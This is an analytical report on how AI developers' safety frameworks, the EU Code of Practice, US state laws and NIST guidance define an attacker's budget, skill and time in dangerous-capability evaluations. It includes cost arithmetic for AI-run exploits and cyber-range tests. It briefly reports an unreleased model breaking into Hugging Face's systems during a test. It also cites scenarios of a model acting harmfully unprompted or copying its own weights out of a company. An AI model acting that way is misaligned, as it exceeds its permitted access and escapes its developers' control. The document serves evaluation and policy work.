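OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reported that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection for the weights and extended monitoring.

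The decision came soon after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the combined response to the two events. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It estimated that monitoring inference increased the compute required by about 20%. A Critical verdict therefore delays training and requires more compute, which gives the company a reason to define the threshold carefully.

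On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went beyond the August finding and concluded that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access". OpenAI released the model two days later, after deciding that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough.

The most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI gave Astra source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of a task). Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas.

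- **Browser:** Astra broke in after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. That took another 12 hours.
- **Operating system:** Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account, all within 12 hours.

The experts helped in the browser test by recognising that the first success didn't count, which an amateur might have missed until the attack failed on a real target.

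Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests used different targets and Irregular's had no public internet access. How to interpret them depends heavily on what counts as "hardened" and whether a few successes are enough for "many" systems.

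### What a budget would have changed

OpenAI reports the hours and subagents used in these attacks but not their dollar cost. A rough calculation shows what effect a budget in the definition might have had. It assumes that all 64 subagents ran the whole time, the most the tests allowed, and uses two hypothetical prices.

| | Browser | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to final success | 41 hours | 12 hours |
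| Maximum subagent-hours | 2,624 | 768 |
| Cost at $1 per subagent-hour | $2,624 | $768 |
| Cost at $10 per subagent-hour | $26,240 | $7,680 |

If computing costs $1 an hour, an amateur with RAND's $1,000 limit could pay for the operating-system attack, and a lone professional with $10,000 could pay for either that or the browser attack. At $10 an hour, the amateur could afford neither, and the professional could afford only the operating-system attack. Whether Astra's browser result passes a limit of $10,000 per exploit would depend on the price of computing, but it would easily pass a limit of $1 million at both prices. These figures cover only the successful runs, so failures would add to the attacker's costs.

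A generous budget would probably not have changed the September verdict, but it would have made the verdict easier to check. OpenAI and Irregular could have spent the same amount on each target, so readers could see whether their results differed because of the targets or the effort. A budget would also have given testers a stopping point in August. Without one, they can always suppose that more computing power would have produced a success, and failures alone can never rule that out.

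The choice could have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High. Irregular estimated that each success cost roughly a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. An attacker with three times the money might therefore get similar results from Sol, the older model, on tasks that both models can do. More money can't make up for every difference in ability, but a budget-based definition would have required OpenAI to find out how much of the difference between High and Critical came from ability and how much from cost.

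Such a threshold would need regular revision. If OpenAI halved its prices, a model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable. That might be the right result, since more attackers could then afford to use the model, but a developer may not want its safety classification to depend on its prices.

OpenAI already considers attackers' resources when it designs safeguards. For Astra, it assessed whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed for a severe attack, and considered both well-resourced groups and smaller operations. Its scenarios include self-spreading attacks on widely used systems, disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. A revised threshold could use the same factors. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it still judged Astra by the 2025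 definition of Critical. It was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The Hugging Face break-in suggests that an assumption about an attacker's budget doesn't cover every threat. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes harmful actions that Astra takes without any malicious user. The assumption of a criminal with $10,000 doesn't apply in that case, because Astra runs on OpenAI's own computers and may have access to its internal systems. A cap based on what outsiders can afford would underestimate this danger, so OpenAI would need a separate resource assumption for it.

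## How Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers describe the attacker

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes weapons-makers by their resources, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe them by their training. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, appears to be current. Its main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but not severe harm.

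| Threshold | Attacker | What the model must do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, critical | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Give them enough uplift in reference scenarios to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Weapons, tracked | The same | Give them enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None |
| Cyberattacks, critical | Not stated | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
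| AI research, acceleration | Not stated | Have sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research, automation | Not stated | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | 4 |

Google's weapons thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. As with OpenAI's 2021 baseline, risk can still rise gradually, because Google may accept weaker safeguards if other public models are as capable and less protected.

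### Who counts as "low to medium resourced"

The framework's glossary doesn't define the phrase. The only clue is that Google, in its reasoning about security, considers these actors unlikely to pose a theft threat "at the level of OC3 groups". RAND's OC3 includes gangs of ten experienced hackers with up to $1 million. The comparison limits how well the actors can hack, but gives little indication of what they can spend on a laboratory. Both one person with $2,000 and a group with $200,000 and no hackers would fit the description.

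Google's wording has the advantage of not restricting the attacker's skill. It covers a trained virologist with $5,000, whom thresholds written for novices exclude. It does exclude a well-funded expert team, and Google has no higher weapons threshold for such teams. Google's tracked level assumes the same attacker and only lowers the amount of harm.

Google's testers seem to work with more detail about attackers than the framework contains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes test questions covering different attacker profiles, resource levels and equipment. Experts also tried to get help from the model for specified actors, and compared it with what those actors could find on the web. The model mostly saved time, and Google judged that this was not enough to add severe harm. Outside testers found that it could save time for technically trained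 users in chemistry and biology, but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less training.

Whether saved time matters depends on the attacker's deadline. If a project takes fourteen months without the model and ten with it, a group whose money runs out after a year succeeds only with the model, while a group with no deadline just finishes sooner. Google's phrase "low to medium resourced" could describe either group.

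This vagueness also makes results hard to compare. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that existing tests of CBRN uplift differ in how they define a non-expert, in their baselines and in their decision rules. They propose common criteria for deciding whether a model helps non-experts more than public tools do.

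### What Security Level 2+ adds

Security Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2, which leaves out insiders, and adds protection against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google gives several examples of what this may involve:

- background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams
- checks of the training data for tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- a response team on duty around the clock
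- red-team exercises that imitate advanced persistent threat groups, skilled hackers who may stay inside a network for months

Google's Level 2+ falls somewhere between RAND's second and third levels. Its aim sounds like RAND's SL3, because RAND puts insiders and criminal syndicates in OC3, but Google has a separate Security Level 3, which may add controls against access by one person acting alone and against data leaving the system. A system at RAND's SL3 should "likely" stop a syndicate, but Google sets no such standard for Level 2+. Google also adopts RAND's goals without committing to RAND's lists of measures.

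For weapons, Google argues against higher security on the grounds that the actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. Like Anthropic's 2025 argument, this is weak if the thief and the user are different people, such as a syndicate and its customer. Google partly recognizes this problem. It warns that a leak could be highly damaging, and it raised the security level to 2+ to guard against non-state thieves and insiders, though the attackers it describes do not include states.

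Google gives a different reason for not recommending higher security for models that could aid cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft, so it concludes that the benefit of higher security would not justify the harm to innovation. This assumes that defenders learn about the threat in time. If a state used a stolen model quietly against a few targets, most defenders would have little to adapt to.

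Google's security levels are recommendations for the whole industry. Google may accept a lower level if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes Level 2+ but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

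### Pricing a cyberattack

Google's cyber threshold doesn't specify an attacker, although the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to specify one in each threat scenario. But Google considers the attacker's costs when it interprets its test results. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google's researchers studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. One or two specialists per case estimated what each phase cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google then used its tests to judge how much cheaper the model would make such attacks on average.

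Whether a saving makes an attack possible still depends on the attacker's budget. If an attack costs $1.2 million and the model makes half of that work 60% cheaper, the total falls by 30%, to $840,000. A syndicate with RAND's limit of $1 million can now afford it, while a state already could and a lone professional with $10,000 still can't. Google's threshold doesn't specify whose budget counts or how large a saving is enough.

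In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hard single-task challenges but none of 13 new challenges that required a full attack in several stages. Google concluded that the model had reached its early-warning level but not its critical one. Google allowed between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. If attempts are independent, 200 failures rule out a success rate above 1.5% with 95% confidence. Ten failures rule out only rates above 26%, so an attacker who made more attempts could still have a good chance of succeeding.

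### When others try harder than the tester

Google acknowledges that other actors "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that field than Google does. For the AI research thresholds, Google may therefore use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work, in addition to formal tests.

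*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model's performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise.

It is less clear which attackers Google has in mind. A group with few resources could not outspend Google by itself, but thousands of users together could. If one of them published a better scaffold, every small group could copy it. A state could also outspend a small testing team, but the weapons thresholds don't cover well-resourced actors.

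Google also doesn't specify how conservative its tests should be. It sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below the critical levels, allows an unquantified safety margin, and adds safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level.

A change in evaluation method can change the size of Google's margin without anyone noticing. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for weapons, and Google at first couldn't rule out the critical level, though it later did. Google then revised its method to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro fell below the alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on one laboratory benchmark and about the same on a virology troubleshooting test. The lower result therefore probably reflects the new method more than a weaker model. The new method may well be more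 accurate, but adopting it did not itself reduce an attacker's opportunities. Google kept its safeguards as a precaution.

There are good reasons for the AI research exception. Daily use across a company should reveal abilities that a short formal test would miss. Google's researchers can use a new model on real problems for months, with computing power that few outsiders have. In the formal test for Gemini 3 Pro, the model had 16 attempts of up to two hours at each of a few research tasks.

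However, the company that spends the most on AI research doesn't necessarily get the most out of a given model. Researchers at a smaller rival might build better scaffolding, or combine a stolen Google model with methods that Google doesn't have. Google also gets evidence about its own progress late, because the acceleration threshold applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up development, whereas a thief could start using the model as soon as they stole the weights. The exception would be safer if Google also estimated what a rival with comparable resources could achieve with the model in its first few months.

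The automation threshold sets the framework's clearest budget, because the model has to do a team's work at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". If the team costs Google $5 million a year, a model that can replace it for $5 million would cross the threshold, but one that needs $50 million would not. This is a sensible test of whether Google would use the model in place of the team, but a state that can't recruit such researchers might pay ten times as much. Google's Gemini 3 Pro report notes that most of its threat models for AI research involve well-resourced actors.

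### Meta's whole scenarios

Meta starts from the disaster it wants to prevent. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 of which dates from April 2026, the company works through four steps:

1. Identify catastrophic outcomes.
2. Describe threat scenarios that could produce each outcome.
3. Identify the abilities a model would need in order to contribute.
4. Test for those abilities.

A model is High risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, which means being a material factor in it. The 2025 version was stricter, requiring the model to "uniquely enable" the scenario. The new wording covers an attacker who might have succeeded without the model but gets substantial help from it.

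Meta says it considered both state and non-state actors and that its scenarios distinguish between high and low skill. The published scenarios are less detailed than this suggests.

| Scenario | Attacker and skill | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out complex chemical or biological work, or make a minor attack more harmful | "Small cells" with low or moderate skill | Not stated |
| Produce a high-impact agent at scale, or upgrade a weaker one | High-skilled group | "Well-resourced" |
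| Speed up development of a novel biological agent | High-skilled group | "Extensive resources" |
| Break into systems with typical security, causing mass casualties or large losses | Not stated | Significantly less cost or time than without frontier AI |
| Find and exploit unknown flaws in popular software | Not stated | The same, for flaws that take expert teams at least a month on average |
| Run scams on a much larger scale | Not stated | Significantly less cost or time than without frontier AI |

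None of these scenarios specifies whether the attacker is a state. Meta gives no dollar budget, team size or deadline for the attacker. The month measures how hard a software flaw is to find, but it is imprecise without a team size, because a month's work is three person-months for three experts and thirty for a team of thirty.

For the cyber scenarios, Meta requires savings in "cost and/or time". Taken literally, that wording covers a model that finds a flaw in one day for $10 million when human experts would have taken a month and charged $100,000. A state in a hurry might pay the $10 million, but a criminal gang would be better off hiring the experts.

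In Meta's biological scenarios, high-skilled groups have plenty of resources and low-skilled cells have an unspecified amount. A lone virologist with $5,000 doesn't fit either description. A wealthy group without scientists might count as a low-skilled cell if it is small enough, but Meta doesn't discuss what such a group could buy.

Judging whole scenarios keeps a model from being considered dangerous merely because it makes one easy step easier. But for complex cyberattacks, Meta also tests whether a model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back.

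### Ten attempts and a "generous token budget"

Meta first gives the model simple hacking challenges and measures the share it solves at least once in ten attempts. If that share is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model Moderate or lower for cyber risk and doesn't need to run harder tests. If all challenges in a category are equally difficult and attempts are independent, 75% corresponds to a success rate of about 13% per attempt.

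The test therefore assumes an attacker who makes ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has only a 40% chance of solving a challenge within ten, so it would be rated Moderate. An attacker who could make a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The challenges are simple and have minimal defences, so this doesn't mean the attacker could cause a catastrophe, but fixing the number of attempts could stop Meta from investigating further.

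The harder tests partly fix a weakness in other cyber ranges, which may have no defenders. For a High rating on network attacks, for example, Meta looks for a model that can break through a simulated company network without setting off any standard alarms. One success in ten attempts is enough. This rule is cautious because attackers can choose the runs that worked, but a real defender may not allow them ten attempts.

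Agents in Meta's tests get "a generous token budget", up to the most text the model can hold at once or until more tokens stop helping. The first limit depends on the model's design, not on the attacker's budget. An attacker with good scaffolding can save notes and restart with an empty context as often as they can afford to. The second limit is more informative because it shows roughly where spending more on the same method stops improving results.

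Meta assumes different attack methods depending on how it releases a model. For a closed model, it considers attackers who use the public interface with the best known jailbreaks and prompts. If it publishes the weights or offers fine-tuning, it also considers attackers who train the model further, and it trains the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the most they could get from it. This is more useful than describing an attacker in general terms, because access determines which methods will work. However, a thief could retrain even a closed model, so considering only prompts and jailbreaks for closed models assumes that Meta keeps the weights safe. Meta does not specify who might steal them, and for Critical models it promises stronger access controls only as far as they are technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

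Meta says it "may" take into account an attacker's money and access to compute, restricted materials or laboratories. This could lower a model's rating if Meta decided attackers lacked the resources for the remaining steps. Without figures, outsiders couldn't check that decision. They may learn more from the reports Meta promises to publish with its models, which should include the time and resources testers used.

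In exploratory plans for testing whether models could control drones and other machines, Meta suggests using only public scaffolding. It reasons that anyone with a much better private version could probably also build specialised models or do the work by hand. This looks doubtful because scaffolding is ordinary software. A skilled programmer could write it for far less than the cost of training a model, and other attackers could then copy it for free.

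Meta's standards for safeguards don't measure the attacker's effort. In its example for biology, a model must respond safely to at least 80% of test questions, and to at least 40% when testers apply a typical set of jailbreaks. Meta may require higher percentages for more dangerous models. It also requires strong evidence that safeguards work before it releases a High-risk model, but it doesn't say how many hours or accounts an attacker should need to defeat them.

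### xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and DeepSeek

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, including those of xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. The table below lists rules from those four companies' 2025 policies. "Not stated" refers only to the rule in the first column.

| Developer and rule | Attacker | Skill | Money | Time | Compute | Scaffolding | Access |
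|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, weapons threshold | Person who isn't a subject expert | Non-expert | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Interactive instruction from the model |
| Amazon, cyber threshold | Moderately skilled actor | For example, undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, elicitation rule | Actors in its threat models | Depends on the threat model | Match the actor's resources; no amount | Not stated | Match the actor's resources; no amount | Tools and multi-agent setups | Includes fine-tuning |
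| xAI, theft of model information | "Motivated non-state actor" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| NVIDIA, risk score | Not stated; the score uses capability, use case and autonomy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSeek | No policy in METR's comparison | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Amazon describes the attacker's skill most precisely, as that of an undergraduate. Magic described a similar attacker but also specified three months and $1 million. Amazon sets neither a time limit nor a budget, so its testers could give a student either a weekend or a year to find a valuable software flaw, and could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

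Microsoft's rule comes closest to solving this problem, because it requires testers to scale up their effort to match the resources available to the relevant attackers. But like Anthropic's former rule about "realistic attackers", it doesn't give the figures that the result depends on.

xAI describes the thief as a "motivated non-state actor", which could mean anyone from an angry hobbyist to a criminal syndicate, so the phrase covers OC1 to OC3. For misuse, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards against requests that "lower the barriers" to making weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons. Whether a request lowers those barriers depends on who is asking. By April 2026 xAI had a policy with a new name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) applies it to tests of weapons, cyber and manipulation abilities.

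METR's comparison includes no Chinese developers. In *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no reported biological or chemical tests of DeepSeek's R1 model as of July 2025. DeepSeek released R1's weights openly, but outsiders had no description of an attacker from the company and no test results from which to infer one.

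## What laws and official codes require developers to assume

The EU's code for advanced AI models specifies a budget for attackers who steal a model, but not for those who misuse one. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but appear to let them decide what resources to assume an attacker has. US federal guidance recommends comparing the testers' resources with the attacker's, but it is voluntary and gives no amounts.

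### The misuser in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means being among the most capable models and able to do widespread harm. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which helps these companies comply. Signing the Code is optional, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The drafters wrote in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

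A company that signs the Code must write scenarios in which its model causes serious harm, and then test the model. Its testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". The attacker's resources therefore depend on the scenario. If it involves a criminal gang, the testers must get at least as much out of the model as the gang could. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail, so a company can write one without specifying the gang's budget.

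Two other rules limit how weak the tests can be. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods whoever the attacker is, for example by adjusting inference compute, building scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. They must also test the model the way customers will probably use it, so a model that customers will run as an agent with tools needs testing with similar tools. Both rules concern which methods testers use more than how much they use them. For example, taking the best of five attempts is the same technique as taking the best of 5,000.

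The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this part of the Code with what eight developers report about their tests. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and best-of-five results in some weapons tests. Nobody can tell whether five attempts satisfy the Code without knowing which attacker they are supposed to match.

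The Code also requires companies to define "measurable" risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities. This may be the best textual argument for stating a budget, because a tier is hard to measure without one, but that inference isn't in the Code.

For safeguards, the Code requires "sufficiently robust" protection against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. It doesn't tie this standard to any particular attacker.

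### Twenty days for the testers

The Code is more specific about testers than about the attackers they imitate. An evaluation team should have:

- access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate
- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- enough staff, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is
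- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most risks and methods

The team also needs relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years of work in the field. Outside evaluators must get adequate resources too. A company can go without outside evaluators only if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the company searches early and can't find anyone qualified.

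The twenty business days, or four weeks, have to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. Many attackers would have longer. Running copies of a model in parallel can make up some of the difference in hacking, where ten copies can search different parts of a program at once. It helps less in a laboratory, where cells take just as long to grow however many copies are giving advice.

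The Code deals with the remaining difference through a safety margin of unspecified size, which must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test.

### Thieves with up to €1 million

Companies must also set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their security should stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no initial access to the company. The criminal syndicate in RAND's OC3 is almost the same, except that its budget is in dollars.

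The goal must also cover insiders. The Code's examples range from disgruntled employees to senior managers, and include an AI model that copies its own weights out of the company. This makes it hard for a developer to exclude employees who have access to the weights, as Anthropic does under ASL-3. The Code does not set an assumed budget for insiders.

The Code doesn't list states, but the goal must include "other expected threat actors", taking into account what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do. The company makes the first judgement about whether to expect states, though one with a very capable model would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them to be interested.

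The Code lists specific protections, including strong encryption, background checks and limits on who can reach the weights. Companies may use alternatives that achieve the same objectives. But the Code doesn't specify how reliably the whole system must stop the attackers named in the goal, whereas RAND at least requires that a system would "likely" stop them. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

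The drafters could use RAND's existing scale of attackers to define a thief, because stealing a model means copying a large file, which is much the same task whatever the model can do. They had no equivalent scale for misuse.

### What the company writes down and who reads it

Before release, a company has to write a Model Report that includes:

- the results of its risk modelling, and its assumptions about how people will use the model
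- how testers elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources they had
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- why the risk is acceptable, what safety margin it used and what would invalidate this reasoning
- the Security Goal, and how its protections meet that goal

None of these items explicitly requires the misuser's budget. The assumptions about use come closest, and a careful company would state the budget there.

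A company must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, by the time the model goes on the market. Companies can redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Companies generally have to update the report every six months for their most capable models. The AI Office can request more detail about the tests.

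According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from August 2, 2026, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it. Companies publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so outside researchers usually can't compare the attackers that different companies assume, though the AI Office can.

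### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. A developer is "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Large developers must also be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

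SB 53 does not appear to mention attackers' resources. Developers can choose whether to describe an attacker when they explain their thresholds. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with this law, and describes those who would benefit from the capabilities in its cyber threshold only as "small organizations". Analysts for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency and is much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

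National standards might eventually specify what kind of attacker developers should assume. The California bill's official digest, reproduced by the legislation tracker Plural Policy, lists national standards among the subjects a framework must address. But a developer only has to describe its approach to incorporating them, so a standard that recommended a particular attacker wouldn't automatically become law in the state.

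New York's RAISE Act is similar in its final form, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended act uses California's revenue limit and also appears to let developers decide what kind of attacker to assume. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also omits third-party audits, so the law doesn't guarantee an independent check of the developer's assumptions.

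The RAISE Act differs in giving a new state office the power to make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This could matter later, but it is unclear whether the office could use that power to specify the attacker developers must assume.

### NIST's advice on mismatched resources

The most detailed US text on attackers is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST, the federal standards agency, issued it in January 2025 as a second public draft for voluntary use, and doesn't appear to have published a final version. It recommends that developers:

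1. Before training, identify who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete and how the model would help. A criminal group and a state may need separate profiles even if they would use the same ability.
2. Get the best performance they can from the model in tests.
3. If an attacker could apply more resources than the testers did, take the difference into account when interpreting the results.
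4. Compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's. If the red team has less, give it extra access or an easier task.
5. Consider leaving a margin of safety for what attackers might learn after release.

The third step is more realistic than the EU's matching rule. NIST accepts that a developer may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, infrastructure or rare expertise, and recommends correcting for the shortfall. But it gives no formula, so two developers could adjust the same result by very different amounts.

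For biology, NIST suggests three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. The virologist with $5,000, who ranks near the bottom of RAND's scale, fits the second category. NIST suggests that developers then consider each attacker's scientific skill, time, access to materials, and ability to obtain and use models. This covers most of what developers need to assume about an attacker's resources, but "some funding" could mean $5,000 or $500,000.

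For cyberattacks, NIST suggests that testers record or control their costs to approximate what an attacker would pay. It also gives a simple way to estimate how much automation helps an attacker. If a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can carry out 25% more attacks in the same period (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The real effect could be smaller, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

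### A $10,000 attacker under each text

Suppose a large developer documents its assumption that anyone who uses its closed model for cyberattacks is a lone professional with $10,000 and several weeks. Its testers use state-of-the-art methods and make 200 attempts, at $50 each, to break into a realistic copy of a power company's network. Every attempt fails, so the developer places the model below its threshold.

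| Text | Would this comply? | What could someone challenge? | What is uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, misuse tests | Possibly | Leaving out richer attackers | How much freedom companies have to decide who is "relevant" |
| EU Code, security goal | No, if the developer assumes the same limit for thieves | The missing attackers with up to €1 million | Whether the goal must also cover states |
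| SB 53 | Probably, if the developer publishes its framework and follows it | Tests that differ from the published description | How fully a developer must explain its thresholds |
| RAISE Act | Probably, from 2027, on the same conditions | The same | Whether the new office will make rules about attackers |
| NIST draft | It fits the advice, but nothing is binding | The evidence for $10,000, and any failure to allow for richer attackers | Whether NIST will finish the guidance |

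The AI Office would have good grounds to question the misuse tests if they assume that no professional gang would spend more than $10,000 on using the model. Every signatory must assess the risk of "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure, and professional gangs are obvious candidates to carry them out. When setting its security goal, the developer must also assume that such a gang might spend €1 million to steal the model, so it would be odd to assume a much lower limit on what the gang would spend to use it.

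The assumed budget matters in testing because it determines how many attempts an attacker can make. If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 independent attempts, and each attempt costs $50, an attacker with $10,000 can make 200 attempts and has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. A gang with $1 million could make 20,000 attempts and would almost certainly succeed, provided that neither the defenders nor the developer stopped it first.

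The developer can't justify a low budget in a test of what the model can do by arguing that its filters would catch a customer who made thousands of attempts. That is a reasonable argument about safeguards, but the developer would need to show separately that its monitoring would stop the gang, even if the gang spread its attempts over many accounts.

In California the same developer would be in a stronger position, because SB 53 appears to set no minimum for the attacker a developer must assume. The developer would be more exposed if it published the $10,000 figure and its testers had spent only $500, since it would not have implemented its own framework. This gives developers an awkward incentive to be vague, because a commitment to consider "realistic attackers" is much harder to break than a precise assumption that a regulator can check.

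### Who should choose the attacker?

There are practical reasons to leave the choice of budget to developers. One figure can't cover every threat, because $10,000 buys many hacking attempts but may not equip a laboratory. Threats also change quickly. The EU's assumption of a thief with €1 million repeats a RAND definition from 2024, before AI agents could do much of a hacker's work. If the official budget were fixed, developers might also test only up to that amount.

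But developers have a financial interest in assuming a weak attacker. The poorer the attacker a company assumes, the less likely its model is to cross a threshold, and crossing one can be expensive, as OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning showed. A company that assumes a richer attacker than its rivals do may bear such costs alone. Even if every company is honest, two reports that a model is below the threshold are hard to compare when one company tested with $1,000 and the other with $100,000.

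Governments may be better judges of attackers than developers are, because they know more about who is planning attacks and with what resources. NIST expects federal agencies to share some of that knowledge by giving developers threat profiles for chemical and biological weapons. It also warns that detailed profiles may be too sensitive to publish. That justifies keeping the details of an attack secret, but publishing an assumed budget and time limit would reveal little to attackers, who already know what they can spend.

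It would probably be better for regulators to set the weakest attacker that developers may assume, as the EU already does for theft, and leave developers free to assume a stronger one. Regulators could also require results at several fixed budgets, such as $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million, which would make models comparable without treating one attacker as the right one. In biology, they would also have to fix the attacker's training, time and laboratory access. The figures would need regular revision, and the Code's drafters have already urged the AI Office to keep issuing guidance as circumstances change.

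## Cyberattack tests: how results change with the budget

Results at several fixed budgets would be easiest to report in cybersecurity, because testers can simulate the target and check automatically whether an attack worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, already plots success against how much computing a model uses. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed one of its simulated company networks for the first time. By November another model was completing a much harder network on every attempt, at a median cost of $168.

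### Simulated networks with a token limit

AISI's narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The easiest tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. In AISI's cyber ranges, a model has to plan a long attack on a whole network, carry it out and recover when something fails.

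AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond to it, and it is not penalized for setting off alerts. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems.

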